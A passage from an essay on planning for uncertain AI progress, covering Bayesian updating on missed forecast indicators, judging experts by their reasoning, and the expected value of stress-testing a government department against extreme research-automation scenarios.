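Leading indicators provide the first real outcomes. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, and named what it might look like: AI completing eight-hour tasks half of the time by about August. When August came, progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate but nowhere near that fast, and Greenblatt said so publicly. Suppose the planner had given the very fast path a 20% chance, and thought that the sign would appear by August with probability 60% on that path and 5% otherwise. When the sign failed to appear, the chance should have fallen to

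(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 9.5%

That halves the probability but leaves it high enough to keep monitoring the scenario. By November 2026, METR was reporting a marked acceleration after all. A planner who had discarded the scenario in August 2025 would have had to develop it again.

Before each check, the expert should also write down why the indicator should move. Suppose an outlier predicts that AI will do 60% of a laboratory's research by the end of 2027 because AI systems will learn to choose good experiments. If the share reaches 60% only because the laboratory has redefined research to include routine testing, the result matches the forecast but doesn't support the reasoning behind it. If AI systems do choose good experiments but a shortage of computing power keeps the share at 45%, the reasoning has some support even though the forecast was too high. An expert who missed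 the number in this way may be more useful to a planner than one who hit 60% for the wrong reason.

### When the scenario never happens

A stress test can be worth running even if no version of its scenario comes true. Suppose the planner tests the department against the outliers' future, in which AI does 99% of a laboratory's research by 2030, and finds that nobody in the department can inspect the laboratory's AI systems without the company's help. The planner gives this future only a 1% chance, but the same gap would cause trouble in milder futures with a combined chance of 8%. If the gap would cost $500 million in any of these futures, closing it saves an expected $45 million, of which only $5 million comes from the scenario in the test.

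The planner should judge the exercise by the weaknesses it found and whether anybody fixed them. If AI is doing 55% of the laboratory's research in 2030, the outliers' forecast was wrong, and the planner should give their views less weight next time. But the inspectors the department hired because of that forecast would still have work to do.

Preparing for an extreme future can also do harm if the plan depends on it. Mowshowitz warns equally against plans that assume more time than there may be and plans that assume everything will happen in 2027, with no fallback if it takes longer. A department that spent its entire budget on emergency measures for 2027 would have nothing left if the same crisis came in 2031. The planner can check for this mistake by testing the same plan against the 3% expert's future, in which AI hardly contributes to research, and asking which preparations the department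 would regret.
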